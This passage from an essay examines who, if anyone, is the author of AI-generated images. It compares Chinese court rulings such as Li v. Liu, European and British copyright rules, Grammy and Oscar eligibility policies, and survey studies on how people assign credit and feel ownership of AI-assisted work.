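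Both men may be right about what they did. Druet modelled the pope's face, very skilfully, while Cattelan had the idea of putting the pope under a meteorite and decided how visitors would come upon him in the room. Most critics care more about Cattelan's contribution. Ana can't use his defence, however, because her prompt contains no comparable idea.

An earlier French case was decided in the assistant's favour. Pierre-Auguste Renoir, in his seventies and with hands crippled by arthritis, directed a young sculptor, Richard Guino, who modelled figures based on Renoir's pictures and ideas. The sculptures were sold as Renoir's. In 1973 France's highest civil court upheld a ruling that Guino was their co-author because they showed his own creative choices.

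Much like the Cara who can't draw, Renoir had excellent judgement but couldn't do the handwork. His judgement made him an author, but Guino was one too, because working in clay left him plenty to decide. If software had done Guino's modelling, Renoir's share of the authorship would have been the same. It is harder to say what would have become of Guino's share.

### The missing designer

If Mara draws the poster, she gets the credit for everything Ana's four words left open. If a generator makes it, no person fills Mara's role. Some people conclude that her credit passes to Ana. They argue that a poster this elaborate must be somebody's work and that software can't be an author, so the author must be the person who asked for it.

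The first step is the weak one, because many elaborate things have no author. One example is *The Urantia Book*, a long volume of supposed revelations. Its followers believed that celestial beings had produced the text in response to questions from a small group of people in Chicago. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that the book could be copyrighted as a compilation, because the group's questions had helped shape its structure and order, but that the supposed divine messages could not. The group did not become the author of the answers merely because it had asked the questions and no other human being was available.

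Gardens are a harder example. In 1984 the artist Chapman Kelley planted two huge ovals of wildflowers in a Chicago park. He sued after the park authority cut the garden back, and in 2011 another federal appeals court ruled that copyright did not cover it, because a garden owes its form to nature. The U.S. Copyright Office compares choosing among AI outputs to tending such a garden. But Kelley chose the species and the shape of the beds, so it seems natural to say he designed the garden, and the court may have been too strict with him. Even so, he didn't design the flowers, and they don't become his work just because nobody else made them.

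It is also odd for credit to pass to Ana automatically. Suppose she sends her four words to a studio that gives some orders to Mara and others to an image generator, and never tells customers which. If Ana becomes the author whenever the generator does the work, her authorship depends on a fact she doesn't know and had no part in, even though she does the same thing in both cases.

A defender could correctly call Ana the poster's largest human contributor if no other person worked on it. That description depends on what other people did, as winning a race depends on the other runners. But it doesn't mean Ana decided any more about the poster, just as a runner who wins because nobody else entered hasn't run any faster.

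The employment rule makes a studio the legal author of its staff's film. By the U.S. Copyright Office's reasoning, Ana couldn't use this rule to claim authorship as the generator's employer, because an AI system can't enter into a binding contract and isn't an author to begin with. The second reason seems more important, because the rule transfers a status that a human maker would otherwise have had, and the generator has no such status to transfer.

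The argument for passing the credit on to the prompter is most tempting when the prompter has done a lot, but even then there may be features of the work that no one decided. If Cara sends notes to Mara, they make the poster together and may disagree about whose idea the rusty funnel was. If Cara sends the same notes to a generator, she can truthfully say that she made every decision anyone made about the poster. But no one decided how to draw the patch of sea she never thought about, so neither she nor Mara is its author.

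Ana is still answerable for what she publishes. If the poster defames a hotel owner, she can't excuse herself by blaming the software. That doesn't make her the author, because she is to blame for putting the poster up, just as newspaper publishers answer for articles they didn't write. Some people think she must be the author, since it seems unfair to blame her for a bad result and give her no credit for a good one, but she can have credit for putting up a good poster too.

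The usual credits for commissioned work already cover most of these people. "Art direction by Cara" would be accurate, and if she drew the layout, she could reasonably add "design". Ana could write "commissioned by Ana", or just say that she asked for it. Most readers would take "Poster by Ana" to mean that she had done Mara's job.

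## Where other countries and awards bodies draw the line

The U.S. Copyright Office doesn't accept that prompts alone can make someone the author of a picture, but someone who only wrote prompts might have a stronger claim in another country. Chinese courts have sided several times with people who wrote prompts, and British law can give somebody the copyright in a work that has no human author.

### Li's portrait

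In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court held that a picture made with Stable Diffusion was a work of fine art and that the man who made it, surnamed Li, was its author. Li had generated the photorealistic portrait of a young woman in February 2023 and posted it on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. He sued after a writer surnamed Liu used it without asking to illustrate a poem.

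The judgment reproduces everything Li typed, which was two lists of words and short phrases, such as "film grain" and "perfect skin", one of things he wanted and one of things he didn't. The lists contain about 160 terms, and Li had copied roughly 120 of them, mostly things to avoid, such as extra fingers and watermarks, from a post in an online forum. The judgment records no editing by hand. Commentators often describe Li's effort as larger than this. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Beijing Internet Court grants copyright to AI-generated image for the first time* (2024) counts more than 150 prompts, and Elmahjub adds that Li edited the result afterwards.

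Li gave the court a video in which he made the picture again:

1. He loaded two free models that other people had trained, typed the two lists, and set the seed and a few other numbers. This gave him a first picture.
2. He changed the weight of one of the two models to 0.75 and got a second.
3. He lowered the seed by one and got a third.
4. He kept that seed, added nine terms, including "shy", "cool pose" and "masterpiece", and got the picture he published.

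Li therefore won with four runs, while the U.S. Copyright Office has refused Jason Allen after 624.

The judges conceded that the model had drawn essentially all the lines and colours. They gave Li credit because he had designed the figure through his prompts and the layout through his settings, and then adjusted the result after seeing it. They also set out a general test. The more a person's request differs from other people's, and the more clearly and specifically it describes the picture's elements and composition, the more the picture reflects that person's own expression.

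This is a sensible test, and Ana would fail both parts, since her request is common and describes no composition. But the court applied it generously to Li. "Masterpiece" and "best quality" are stock phrases, and he lowered the seed by one without being able to predict the effect. His better evidence was his claim to have learned by experiment how the picture's proportions affect the figure, with a square giving a close-up and a ratio of 3 to 2 showing the upper body. He also held the seed and settings constant in the last step, so the new words caused the final change.

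The judges also compared Li with a client who commissions a painting. They said the painter usually counts as the creator because the painter has a will and uses judgement. A generative model has no will, so they reasoned that it can't rival its user as the creator, and that the user is simply creating with a tool. This repeats the argument about the missing designer and has the same weakness. But the court still required some original human input, so it wouldn't give Ana the copyright merely because no one else could claim it.

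### Half a heart

The next well-known case involved much more work. Lin Chen, a designer in Shanghai, made a night scene in which half a heart floats on a river and its reflection completes the shape. According to 央视网's *AI生成作品究竟有没有著作权?* (2025), a report by China's state broadcaster, Lin revised the keywords dozens of times to change the size, number, lighting and shape of the heart balloons. The heart still wasn't good enough, so Lin corrected it in Photoshop, fed the result back into the generator and continued from there.

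An inflatables maker from Hangzhou, Gaosi Membrane Technology, and a property developer in Changshu, Jiangsu province, used the picture in their advertising. They had also put up a real inflatable half-heart on a lake. The broadcaster reports that Lin filed the claim in the Changshu People's Court. Kangxin's *Jiangsu Courts’ Intellectual Property Judicial Protection Status in 2024* also credits that court with the province's first case about a text-to-image picture, and the country's second. Elmahjub mistakenly places the case in the Hangzhou Internet Court, probably because Gaosi is from Hangzhou.

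The court ruled for Lin in October 2024 and publicised the decision the following March. China IP Law Update's *Chinese Court Again Rules AI-Generated Images Are Eligible for Copyright Protection* describes how the judges logged into Midjourney during the proceedings to check how the prompts and pictures had changed. They held that the prompt revisions and retouching reflected Lin's own selection and arrangement. The court ordered the defendants to pay 10,000 yuan and the inflatables company to apologise on its Xiaohongshu account for three consecutive days.

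Lin won only part of the case. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (2025), the copyright covered only the flat picture, and the companies could build their installation because half a heart floating on water is an idea that many earlier works had used.

Lin's case is the closest Chinese parallel to Allen's, since both revised their Midjourney prompts many times and used Photoshop. But Lin also fed a corrected picture back into the generator, which steered it and gave it an expressive input. The judges in Changshu could review the picture's whole history, whereas Allen refused to show anyone his prompts. The Copyright Office might have protected Lin's corrections to the heart, but probably not the rest of the picture.

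A court in Wuhan ruled the same way for a woman surnamed Wang, whose AI picture had appeared in an advertisement for an AI painting course. According to China Daily, Wang said she had conceived the idea, entered the keywords and made adjustments, and the court linked the finished picture to that process.

### The butterfly chairs

Feng Runjuan's prompt was much closer in length to Ana's. Feng, a designer, asked Midjourney for a "children's chair with jelly texture" in the shape of a cute pink butterfly, with a glass texture and a light background. She posted three of the images on Xiaohongshu, unedited and with the prompts attached, hoping to interest a furniture maker. One company got in touch, but the negotiations failed. The defendants then entered similar prompts into Midjourney, modified the images over several rounds, and manufactured the chairs.

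In March 2025 the Zhangjiagang People's Court, also in Jiangsu, rejected Feng's claim for 200,000 yuan. *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the court required a user to document the creative process and show individual choices and modifications that changed the system's first output, which Feng could not do. The court didn't reject AI pictures in general. Elmahjub adds that the judges wanted evidence of choices about visible features such as layout, proportion, perspective and line, and regarded the prompts themselves as mere ideas.

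The court also held it against Feng that she couldn't reproduce the chairs from almost identical prompts, but this is a weak reason. Li could repeat his portrait because he had the seed and the model files, which shows he kept good records. Someone who typed "dreamy" and wrote down the seed could also repeat the result. Feng's real difficulty was that she had chosen a chair's material, shape and colour but nothing about how any particular chair would be drawn.

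According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, the three decisions in Beijing, Changshu and Zhangjiagang apply one principle to different facts. People who refine their prompts and pictures over several rounds tend to win, while people who claim the first output of a single pass tend to lose. That seems right, although one court accepted only a few rounds of refinement from Li. Feng's prompt was also much more definite than "dreamy retro travel poster", since anyone could check whether a picture included the pink butterfly chair it described.

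### Proving it afterwards

In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court, which had protected Li's portrait, refused to protect a picture of a cat-shaped crystal pendant. A content creator surnamed Zhou said he had made the picture with AI software and that a former business partner had used it without permission. He had kept no record of how he made it. According to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*, Zhou offered a reconstruction made during the lawsuit with a function that generates a text description from a finished picture. The court found that this revealed nothing about his original prompts. Zhou lost the case and his appeal.

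Li had also reconstructed his picture for the court, but he used the original prompts and settings, and they produced the same image. Zhou's method would work on any picture, including one he had found in an archive, and would also produce a detailed prompt for Ana's poster.

Judge Wang Yanjie, commenting on the decision, said that making a picture with AI takes much less intellectual effort than painting one, so courts have to look at each case to see what the person put in. The judge advised people to keep their prompts, sketches, and records of what they selected and changed. Keeping records is a practical way to show a person's reasons, which may otherwise be invisible, but it favours people who expect to be sued. Zhou may have thought hard about his pendant, but he had to prove it, which an artist who paints one by hand doesn't usually have to do.

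Authorship is easier to prove when the person's contribution exists outside the generator. A criminal court in Guangzhou gave two people eight-month suspended sentences for recording and reselling more than 1,700 audiovisual works made with the help of a games company's AI tools. The defendants argued that the short dramas were unprotected machine output. Mondaq's *China court decision on AI copyright creation and copying* reports that the court disagreed because the creators had supplied original scripts, plot outlines and detailed prompts. A civil court in Wuhan has since held a company liable for reposting all 47 episodes of a rival's AI-assisted drama under a new title, according to 经视直播's *湖北首例AI短剧著作权侵权案宣判* (2026), a Chinese television report. Someone who writes a script is its author even if no generator is ever used, and Ana has nothing comparable.

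### Owning the prompt

If Ana can't own the poster, perhaps she can own the words of her prompt. A Shanghai company tried to claim this for six sets of English prompts it had written for Midjourney. They asked for jellyfish, butterflies, gem trees, mushrooms and koi in the Art Nouveau style of Alphonse Mucha, drawn by hand on papyrus like pages from a biological encyclopedia. When similar pictures appeared on another Xiaohongshu account, the company sued, alleging that its prompts had been copied.

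The Huangpu District People's Court dismissed the claim, as China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People’s Court* (2026) reports. According to City News Service's *Shanghai Court Issues Landmark AI Prompt Copyright Ruling*, the court accepted that the prompts showed some creative intent, but found their descriptions of styles and materials conventional and without distinctive aesthetic judgement. Shanghai's higher court later drew attention to the case because no Chinese court had ruled on prompts before.

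The decision is about text, so it doesn't settle who is the author of a picture. It is still the Chinese ruling that bears most directly on style words, and it weighs against protecting them. Jellyfish on papyrus in the manner of Mucha is a more unusual request than Ana's "dreamy retro travel poster". If a list like that is too conventional to protect as writing, a Shanghai court would not protect Ana's phrase either.

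### What China's top court left open

None of these decisions binds the whole country. On September 7, 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued its first set of opinions on disputes involving AI. 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), the court's announcement, explains that it deliberately left open the questions on which it couldn't find a consensus. One of them is whether AI output can be a copyright work. According to 安 (2026), in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*, a report by the business news outlet Yicai, the court wrote in its accompanying commentary that a work requires human creation, originality and a definite form, and that scholars and judges disagree about whether AI output can meet these requirements.

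The same opinions do settle the matching question for patents. A person who uses AI counts as the inventor if they make a creative contribution to the invention's substantive features. A similar copyright rule is fairly easy to imagine, and China's current five-year plan calls for rules on who owns AI-generated material. For now, the outcome for people in Li's position depends on which court they go to and how good their records are.

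### Free and creative choices

In the European Union, a work must be its author's own intellectual creation, meaning that it reflects the author's personality through free and creative choices. The EU's highest court applied this standard to jeans and T-shirts in *Cofemel* (2019) and held that a striking visual effect isn't enough to make a design a work. Ana's poster therefore doesn't qualify as a work just because it is beautiful.

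Elmahjub reports that when EU member governments compared their positions in 2024, they generally agreed that copyright requires significant human involvement. One of the few decisions they could cite came from the Municipal Court in Prague in October 2023. A man had asked DALL-E for a picture of two parties signing a business contract in a formal setting, such as a law firm's office in Prague, with only their hands visible. A law firm copied the picture onto its website, and he sued. The court ruled against him. He had offered no evidence beyond his own word that he had prompted the system, and the court thought the prompt was in any case only the theme or idea of a picture.

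The decision isn't a strong precedent, because a claimant with better evidence might have forced the court to say more about prompts. The claimant in this case did choose the framing by asking for "only the hands". Choices like that help make a photographer an author, so someone could reasonably think he deserved a little credit for it.

In February 2026 a local court in Munich ruled on three logos that the claimant had made with a generative system and a rival had copied. It held that prompting can in principle make someone an author if the person's creative choices dominate the result and are recognisable in it. The claimant lost because his instructions had left the design to the software, and the time he had spent on prompting made no difference. The court's position is quite close to that of the American professors who would accept a sufficiently detailed prompt. Under it, the page about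 the deckchair might count as authorship in Munich, though it wouldn't in Washington. Ana's prompt would fail in Munich, as the logos did.

### Britain's author by arrangement

British law has the most promising rule for Ana. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers works that a computer generates without any human author. It treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating the work as its author, and protects the work for 50 years. This seems to fit her case, since the rule doesn't require her to have decided anything about the steamer.

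It isn't clear that Ana made the arrangements, though. She typed four words, while the developer collected the training pictures, built the model and ran the computers. The nearest British case is *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games*, about an arcade pool game. In 2006 the High Court held that the programmer, not the player, was the author of the images on the screen, because the player had contributed no artistic skill and hadn't made the arrangements for them. Ana seems more like the player, although a prompt gives her more choice than the game gave its players. A work also has to be original, and lawyers have never agreed on how a work without an author can meet that requirement.

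The government has consulted on whether the rule suits modern generative systems. Elmahjub reports that the government expressed uncertainty and left the law unchanged pending further review. Even if the rule favoured Ana, it would settle only who holds the rights, as the American employment rule does for film studios. India has a similar provision, which names the person who causes a computer-generated work to be created.

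### Japan and South Korea

Japan has no such statute, and its officials decide case by case. Guidelines from May 2024 list four factors: the amount and content of the prompts, the number of attempts, whether the person selected from several outputs, and what the person added afterwards. Under the guidelines, the number of attempts doesn't matter in itself, but it can support a claim when the person checks each result and revises the instructions. So Ben's 200 runs would do little to support his claim unless he had revised his requests in response to what he saw.

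South Korea's copyright commission takes roughly the same position as the United States, registering what people contribute and excluding what the system generates. At the end of 2023 it registered *AI Suro's Wife*, a film assembled from AI-generated material, as a compilation. The protection therefore covers the selection and arrangement of the material, and a single unedited picture has no arrangement to register.

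### The Grammys and the Oscars

Awards bodies can set whatever eligibility rules they like, and they don't have to decide who owns a work. In 2023 the Recording Academy, which gives out the Grammys, barred works with no human authorship from every category. For other works, the human contribution must be "meaningful and more than de minimis" (more than trivial) and of the kind the category rewards. For example, a song entered for songwriting needs music or words written by a person, and one entered for performance needs a person's performance.

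The rule allows some uses of AI. The Beatles' "Now and Then", which was made using AI software to separate John Lennon's voice from a piano on an old cassette, won a Grammy in 2025. The singer who records her own tune at the piano and lets a system produce it could enter the result for its writing but not its production. Ana's "dreamy retro pop" song would be ineligible in every relevant category because it has no human melody, lyric or performance.

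The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences was vaguer in its April 2025 rules for the following year's Oscars. It announced that AI tools "neither help nor harm the chances" of a nomination, and that voters would consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative authorship. That is a reasonable thing for voters to consider, but the rules set no threshold for it.

Music services have focused more on how much of a track is AI-generated. Since 2025 the streaming service Deezer has labelled albums containing fully AI-generated tracks and kept those tracks out of its recommendations. In January 2026 Bandcamp banned music that AI generates "wholly or in substantial part". That month, the Swedish music industry removed a popular song from its official chart under a rule against mainly AI-generated music, although the song's producers said they had shaped it carefully.

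These rules can exclude people whom a copyright court might protect. Someone might write a melody, have a system perform it, and spend a month replacing one section after another. That person has decided a great deal, but AI still generated a substantial part of the recording, so Bandcamp would presumably reject it. Services have their own reasons for these rules, such as keeping their catalogues from filling up with songs that took a few seconds each, so a ban from Bandcamp is poor evidence about authorship.

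### The outcomes compared

None of the decisions in the table protects an output made from a vague style prompt alone. Of the rules covered here, only the British statute might, and no court has applied it to a prompt like Ana's.

| Jurisdiction or body | What the person did | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Beijing Internet Court (*Li v. Liu*, 2023) | Entered about 160 terms, most of them copied, and ran the system four times without hand editing | Protected | Choices in the prompts and settings, then adjustment |
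| China, Changshu (half-heart picture, 2024) | Revised prompts dozens of times, retouched by hand and fed the picture back in | Picture protected, but not the idea of the installation | Own selection and arrangement, which the judges checked in the account |
| China, Wuhan (Wang's picture) | Entered keywords and made adjustments | Protected | A link between the process and the picture |
| China, Guangzhou (short dramas) | Supplied scripts, plot outlines and detailed prompts | Protected | Distinctive human expression in the dramas |
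| China, Zhangjiagang (butterfly chairs, 2025) | Typed a short description and kept three unedited pictures | Refused | No documented individual choices |
| China, Beijing Internet Court (cat pendant, 2025) | Offered only a later reconstruction | Refused | No proof of creative input |
| China, Shanghai (Mucha prompts) | Claimed six sets of prompts as works in themselves | Refused | Conventional descriptions of style and material |
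| Czech Republic, Prague (2023) | Typed a short prompt for a contract signing | Refused | No proof of authorship, and the prompt was only an idea |
| Germany, Munich (2026) | Prompted a system for three logos | Refused | The software settled the design |
| United Kingdom (1988 Act) | Made the necessary arrangements for a work with no human author | 50 years' protection | Statute, untested on prompts |
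| Japan (2024 guidelines) | Depends on prompts, revision, selection and additions | Case by case | Degree of creative contribution |
| South Korea (*AI Suro's Wife*, 2023) | Assembled a film from generated material | Arrangement registered | Human selection and arrangement |
| Recording Academy | Must contribute more than trivially to what the category rewards | Eligible | Human authorship rule |
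| Motion picture Academy (2025 rules) | May use AI tools freely | Eligible | Voters weigh the human role |
| Bandcamp (2026) | Generated all or a substantial part of a track | Banned | Amount of AI in the music |

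## Whom audiences credit, and who feels like the author

Courts and awards bodies have to give reasons for what they count as authorship, but other people can give or withhold credit without explaining why. Psychologists were measuring how people assign credit before Midjourney existed.

In October 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made by an early image generator trained on old paintings. The price was $432,500, more than 40 times the auction house's estimate. Obvious, the Paris collective that had selected, printed and marketed the picture, told reporters that an artificial intelligence had "managed to create art". The collective kept the money and gave none to Robbie Barrat, a teenage programmer whose published code it had apparently adapted.

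Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, tested whether describing an AI as an artist rather than a tool changes whom people credit. They gave about 320 online workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a story about how AI art gets made. Half read that a human artist had used the AI as a tool, and half read that the AI was itself an artist. People who read about an AI artist held the human artist less responsible for the picture, and the engineer who had built the algorithm more responsible. When they divided $400,000 in prize money or fines among the humans, they also gave less to the artist and more to the engineer. Judging from the test statistics, describing the AI as an artist reduced the human artist's responsibility by roughly 0.4 standard deviations and the money they were assigned by roughly 0.6.

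The wording alone may not have caused this. Epstein and colleagues point out that their AI artist both acted more independently and was described in more human terms, so readers may have thought the two stories described different events. Still, calling a generator "just a tool" probably raises the credit Ana gets, and saying "the AI painted it" probably lowers it.

Whatever the wording, participants ranked the artist first, then the curator who chose the picture and took it to auction, then the engineer, and last the crowd whose work had trained the system. The artist's top ranking gives Ana little support, because the artist in the story trained the algorithm. Ana's role is closer to the curator's, though the curator, unlike Ana, had several pictures to choose from.

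Formosa, Bankins and colleagues, in *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, asked 602 people about a writer who gets a low, medium or high degree of help with a short novel from either a human or an AI assistant. The more help the writer had, the less credit people gave the writer, whether the help came from a human or an AI. But they gave a human assistant more credit as an author than an AI that had done the same amount.

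This is relevant to the argument that Ana gets the designer's credit when there is no designer. Participants withheld some credit from the AI but did not give it to the writer. They also thought it more important to disclose help from a human than from an AI, presumably because leaving a person out wrongs them.

### Robin's blog post

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, surveyed 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore. Each read about Robin, who skims a blog post and then publishes it. Depending on the version, Robin has written the post by hand with information from the internet, or generated it with either a standard language model such as ChatGPT or a model tuned on Robin's own earlier writing. The post turns out to be full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants then rated how much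 credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

| Country | Credit: standard model compared with no AI | Credit: tuned model compared with standard model | Blame: standard model compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | +14.3 | +11.4 |
| United States | −24.7 | +17.6 | +5.5 (not significant) |
| China | −11.8 | +5.1 (not significant) | −3.1 (not significant) |
| Singapore | No usable data | +17.6 | No usable data |

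Using a standard model reduced the credit Robin received by 0.59 to 0.96 standard deviations, a large effect for such surveys. It didn't significantly reduce blame anywhere, and British participants blamed Robin more for producing the disinformation with AI than for writing it by hand.

In every country, people also gave Robin more blame for the bad post than credit for the good one. This is weaker evidence, because credit and blame were rated on separate scales, and 60 points of one may not equal 60 points of the other. The comparison with the handwritten post avoids that problem.

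The asymmetry makes sense if people credit Robin for making something and blame Robin for publishing it. One American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." People could blame Ana for a defamatory poster for the same reason.

Robin regained nearly all of the credit when the model was tuned, and participants explained that the post drew on Robin's own work. Audiences therefore seem to accept a claim like the one Adam Dryden could make for a generator trained on his own pictures. But Earp and colleagues didn't tell participants what Robin had typed, so their results can't show how much a better prompt would have increased Robin's credit.

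### What an AI label does

Labels affect how people value a work as well as whom they credit. Haoran Chu and Sixiao Liu had volunteers read two versions of the same story, one by a human author and one by ChatGPT. The Star's *When it comes to literature, AI is still no match for humans* (2024) reports that the volunteers found the ChatGPT stories as compelling as the human ones but less captivating. According to Free Malaysia Today's *When it comes to literature, AI is still no match for humans* (2024), readers were also critical of texts they presumed an AI had written, even when a person had. In those cases, the criticism reflects the presumed author rather than any AI writing.

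News seems to be different. *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”* reviewed 47 studies, 28 of which reported how an AI byline affected an article's credibility. Most of these found no effect, or one that depended on the topic and the label's wording. A few found that credibility fell, and a few that it rose. Perhaps readers mainly want news to be accurate, while readers of a story also want somebody to have meant it.

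If a poster labelled "made with AI" sells for less or gets a worse review, that is weak evidence about authorship. The label would fit Ana's poster and Cara's equally well, though Cara moved the pier and Ana moved nothing. People do respond to more detail when they get it. UQ SchoolsNet's *Rethinking authorship in the Age of AI* summarises a survey in which respondents changed their minds about whether a text had a human author once they learned how it had been produced.

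### Signing a postcard that doesn't feel like yours

Researchers use the term psychological ownership for the feeling that something is "mine", whether or not it legally is. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) compared users' sense of ownership with whom they named as the author when they had to name one.

In one study, 30 people each produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and posted them on a website. For one card, the AI supplied the text. For another, participants chose among three AI texts, and for a third they could change up to 30 words of an AI draft. They wrote the remaining card themselves. Afterwards they marked whom each text should belong to, on a scale from "me" to "AI".

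People felt much less ownership of the three AI-assisted cards than of the one they had written themselves, with no significant difference among the three. Even so, for each AI-assisted card, only six or seven of the 30 participants named the AI as an author, and most signed only their own names. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) cites similar findings by Wasi and colleagues. Their participants would claim authorship of text they didn't feel they owned, and felt less ownership of AI-written poems than of AI-written emails.

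So people who call a generated poster "mine" may not quite believe it, and a signature is poor evidence of how the signer feels. Whether people credit the AI also depends on the form they fill in. In a second experiment, with 96 people, Draxler and colleagues replaced the blank author box with a menu that included the AI, and 71 people chose the AI. When they described the ghostwriter as a woman or man called Sasha, 79 credited Sasha.

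The postcard study weakens Ben's case. People felt no more in control when they chose among three texts than when they received one, but editing did make them feel more in control. Three texts are far fewer than 800 posters, though, and a sample of 30 could easily miss a small difference. Ana may also feel more in control than the participants did, because they hadn't written a prompt. The researchers had prepared the texts in advance and added a three-second pause so that the AI would seem to be working.

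Half of the 30 participants received texts from a model tuned on their own writing, but this didn't increase their sense of ownership. That is odd, because readers gave Robin a good deal of credit for the same thing. The tuning was light, which may explain the difference. It is also possible that outsiders consider where the text came from, while users remember doing no work on it.

### Three words, 50 words, 150 words

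Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, came closer to testing a prompt like Ana's. They asked 31 people for stories of 150 to 200 words, each about three given nouns, such as apple, doctor and house. Participants wrote one story unaided. For the others they gave GPT-3.5 a prompt of at least three, 50 or 150 words, and they couldn't revise it after seeing the story. They then rated their ownership from 1 to 7:

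| What the participant wrote | Average felt ownership |
|---|---|
| A prompt of three words or more | 1.80 |
| A prompt of 50 to 100 words | 3.90 |
| A prompt of 150 to 200 words | 4.57 |
| The whole story | 6.29 |

A score of 1.80 is close to the bottom of the scale. Most people who typed the minimum entered only the three nouns, and they evidently didn't feel the story was theirs.

Longer prompts increased people's sense of ownership because of what they wrote in them. Of the 62 longer prompts, 58 contained some of the plot and only four contained just instructions. The stories then resembled the prompts more closely, and people felt more ownership when the resemblance was stronger. Someone who reached 150 words by pasting in "masterpiece" and "best quality" might not feel the same ownership, but we can't tell from this experiment.

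In a second experiment, with 34 new people, longer prompts no longer increased the sense of ownership. Prompts of at least 150, 175 and 200 words scored 4.69, 4.70 and 4.54, compared with 6.19 for writing the story. Some participants typed more words than the story contained and still felt that it was less theirs. If effort produced the sense of ownership, theirs should have been the strongest. But they hadn't chosen the sentences, which is Ted Chiang's point about novels.

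Developers could design interfaces that encourage longer prompts. Joshi and Vogel also tested a submit button that people had to hold for up to 20 seconds if their prompt was short, and the average prompt grew from 35 words to 77. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reports that such designs can also make people feel more ownership.

Feeling ownership has some practical importance. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) found that people felt less ownership of personal goals that a language model had written for them, and that those who felt more ownership were more likely to have acted on their goals two weeks later. But even if the feeling predicts what people do, they can still be wrong about who made something.

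### "I wanted zombies"

The best recent comparison for pictures is *Who Shaped What?* (2026), by Riya Sahni (not the Ankit Sahni who made *SURYAST*), Dierk and colleagues. Twenty people at a large software company edited two photographs, each towards a mood they picked from a list. For one photograph, they marked an area and typed what they wanted there. For the other, the AI proposed edits based on the picture and the mood. People could accept, reject or redirect these edits, and could still make their own requests.

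The 20 participants then rated their part in the creative decisions on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant the AI had made them all. The median was 5 when people started the edits and 4 when the AI proposed them. Fourteen rated themselves lower with the AI's proposals, four higher and two the same. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the two tasks used different photographs and moods, so the result is suggestive at best.

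When discussing particular edits, eleven people separated asking for a thing from deciding how it looked. "I wanted zombies," said one. "I didn't know what specific kind of zombies." Another had chosen to hang a garland of flowers on a figure but credited the AI with the flowers. Without legal training, they had drawn a distinction very like copyright law's between idea and expression, and they used it to give themselves less credit.

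Participants disagreed about whether effort made the work theirs. One who kept having to redirect bad suggestions felt that this was "doing the heavy lifting". Another corrected a road repeatedly, then gave up and told the AI "you win", and counted the road as the AI's despite that work. Sahni and colleagues conclude that the amount of recorded activity is a poor guide to creative contribution.

People may also miss some of the software's influence. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues suggesting that AI has limited influence on the general direction of a joint project but more on small decisions, which users don't always notice. If so, even users who try to be fair will tend to give themselves too much credit.

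None of these experiments has people supply their own drawing, as Cara does. The closest evidence is the credit Robin got for the tuned model, but Robin's old writing didn't appear in the new post the way Cara's sketch appears in her poster.

### Could enough people make Ana an author?

Epstein and colleagues are careful to report who participants think deserves credit, not who actually deserves it, and their results suggest why. If the tool story and the agent story described the same events, the artist deserved the same credit in both, so at least one group of readers was wrong. A larger survey would measure that error more precisely but would not remove it.

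A serious objection to separating these two questions is that some statuses exist because people recognise them, and authorship might partly be one of them. A club's president, for example, is president because the members treat them as president. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) describes the author as a moral and social category that allocates credit and blame and underlies rights of recognition. Cao, who thinks that authorship depends on a person's reasons, nevertheless reports the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's view that once the art world, the media and the public widely accept an AI image as art, it is art in social practice, whatever criteria philosophers propose. By the same reasoning, if galleries hung posters made from four-word prompts under the names of the people who typed the prompts, and buyers and critics accepted this, those people would be the posters' authors.

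Film crews, magazines and novelists have different customs about who gets which credit, and no fact about pictures makes one custom correct. *When No One Owns the Judgment* argues that a record of who contributed what can't by itself determine whether AI help should reduce someone's professional credit, because that depends on the norms of the setting.

We think public recognition alone doesn't make someone an author. If it did, a politician would be the author of a ghostwritten memoir whenever the public believed he wrote it. In fact the public would be mistaken, and should change its mind when it learns who wrote the book. Buyers credited the late Renoir sculptures to Renoir alone until a court found that they showed Richard Guino's own choices. A defender of the social view can answer that the court was part of the same practice and was correcting the rest of it. That is true, but the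 court made the correction by asking who had decided what, and authorship can't be assigned arbitrarily in a practice that corrects itself this way.

*AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship* notes that some writers want to recognise AI systems as authors when they produce original work with little human help. Ana's poster could well be such a work. A society that decided authorship purely by agreement could name Ana, the generator or the company that trained it as the author.

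The social view doesn't yet support her claim to authorship. Readers took credit away from Robin for using a standard model, and the people who typed three words hardly felt that the stories were theirs. The Grammys would reject her song. Customs might change, but if "author" came to include anyone who asks for something, people would need a new word for what Mara does.

### An experiment on four words

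No experiment described here tests a vague style prompt on its own. The postcard writers typed no prompt. Joshi and Vogel's shortest prompts named objects instead of a style, and produced text. The people in Sahni and colleagues' study did start from a mood, but they applied it to an existing photograph and kept making decisions.

A suitable experiment would have to separate vagueness from shortness. Suppose 500 people each make a travel poster with the same generator, in five groups of 100:

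1. One group types four words that name only a style and the kind of object, such as "dreamy retro travel poster", and keeps the first result.
2. Another types four words that describe a scene, such as "rusty ferry, empty pier", and keeps the first result.
3. Another names a style and picks one of 40 results.
4. Another names a style and then makes five local changes.
5. The last group supplies a rough sketch along with the style.

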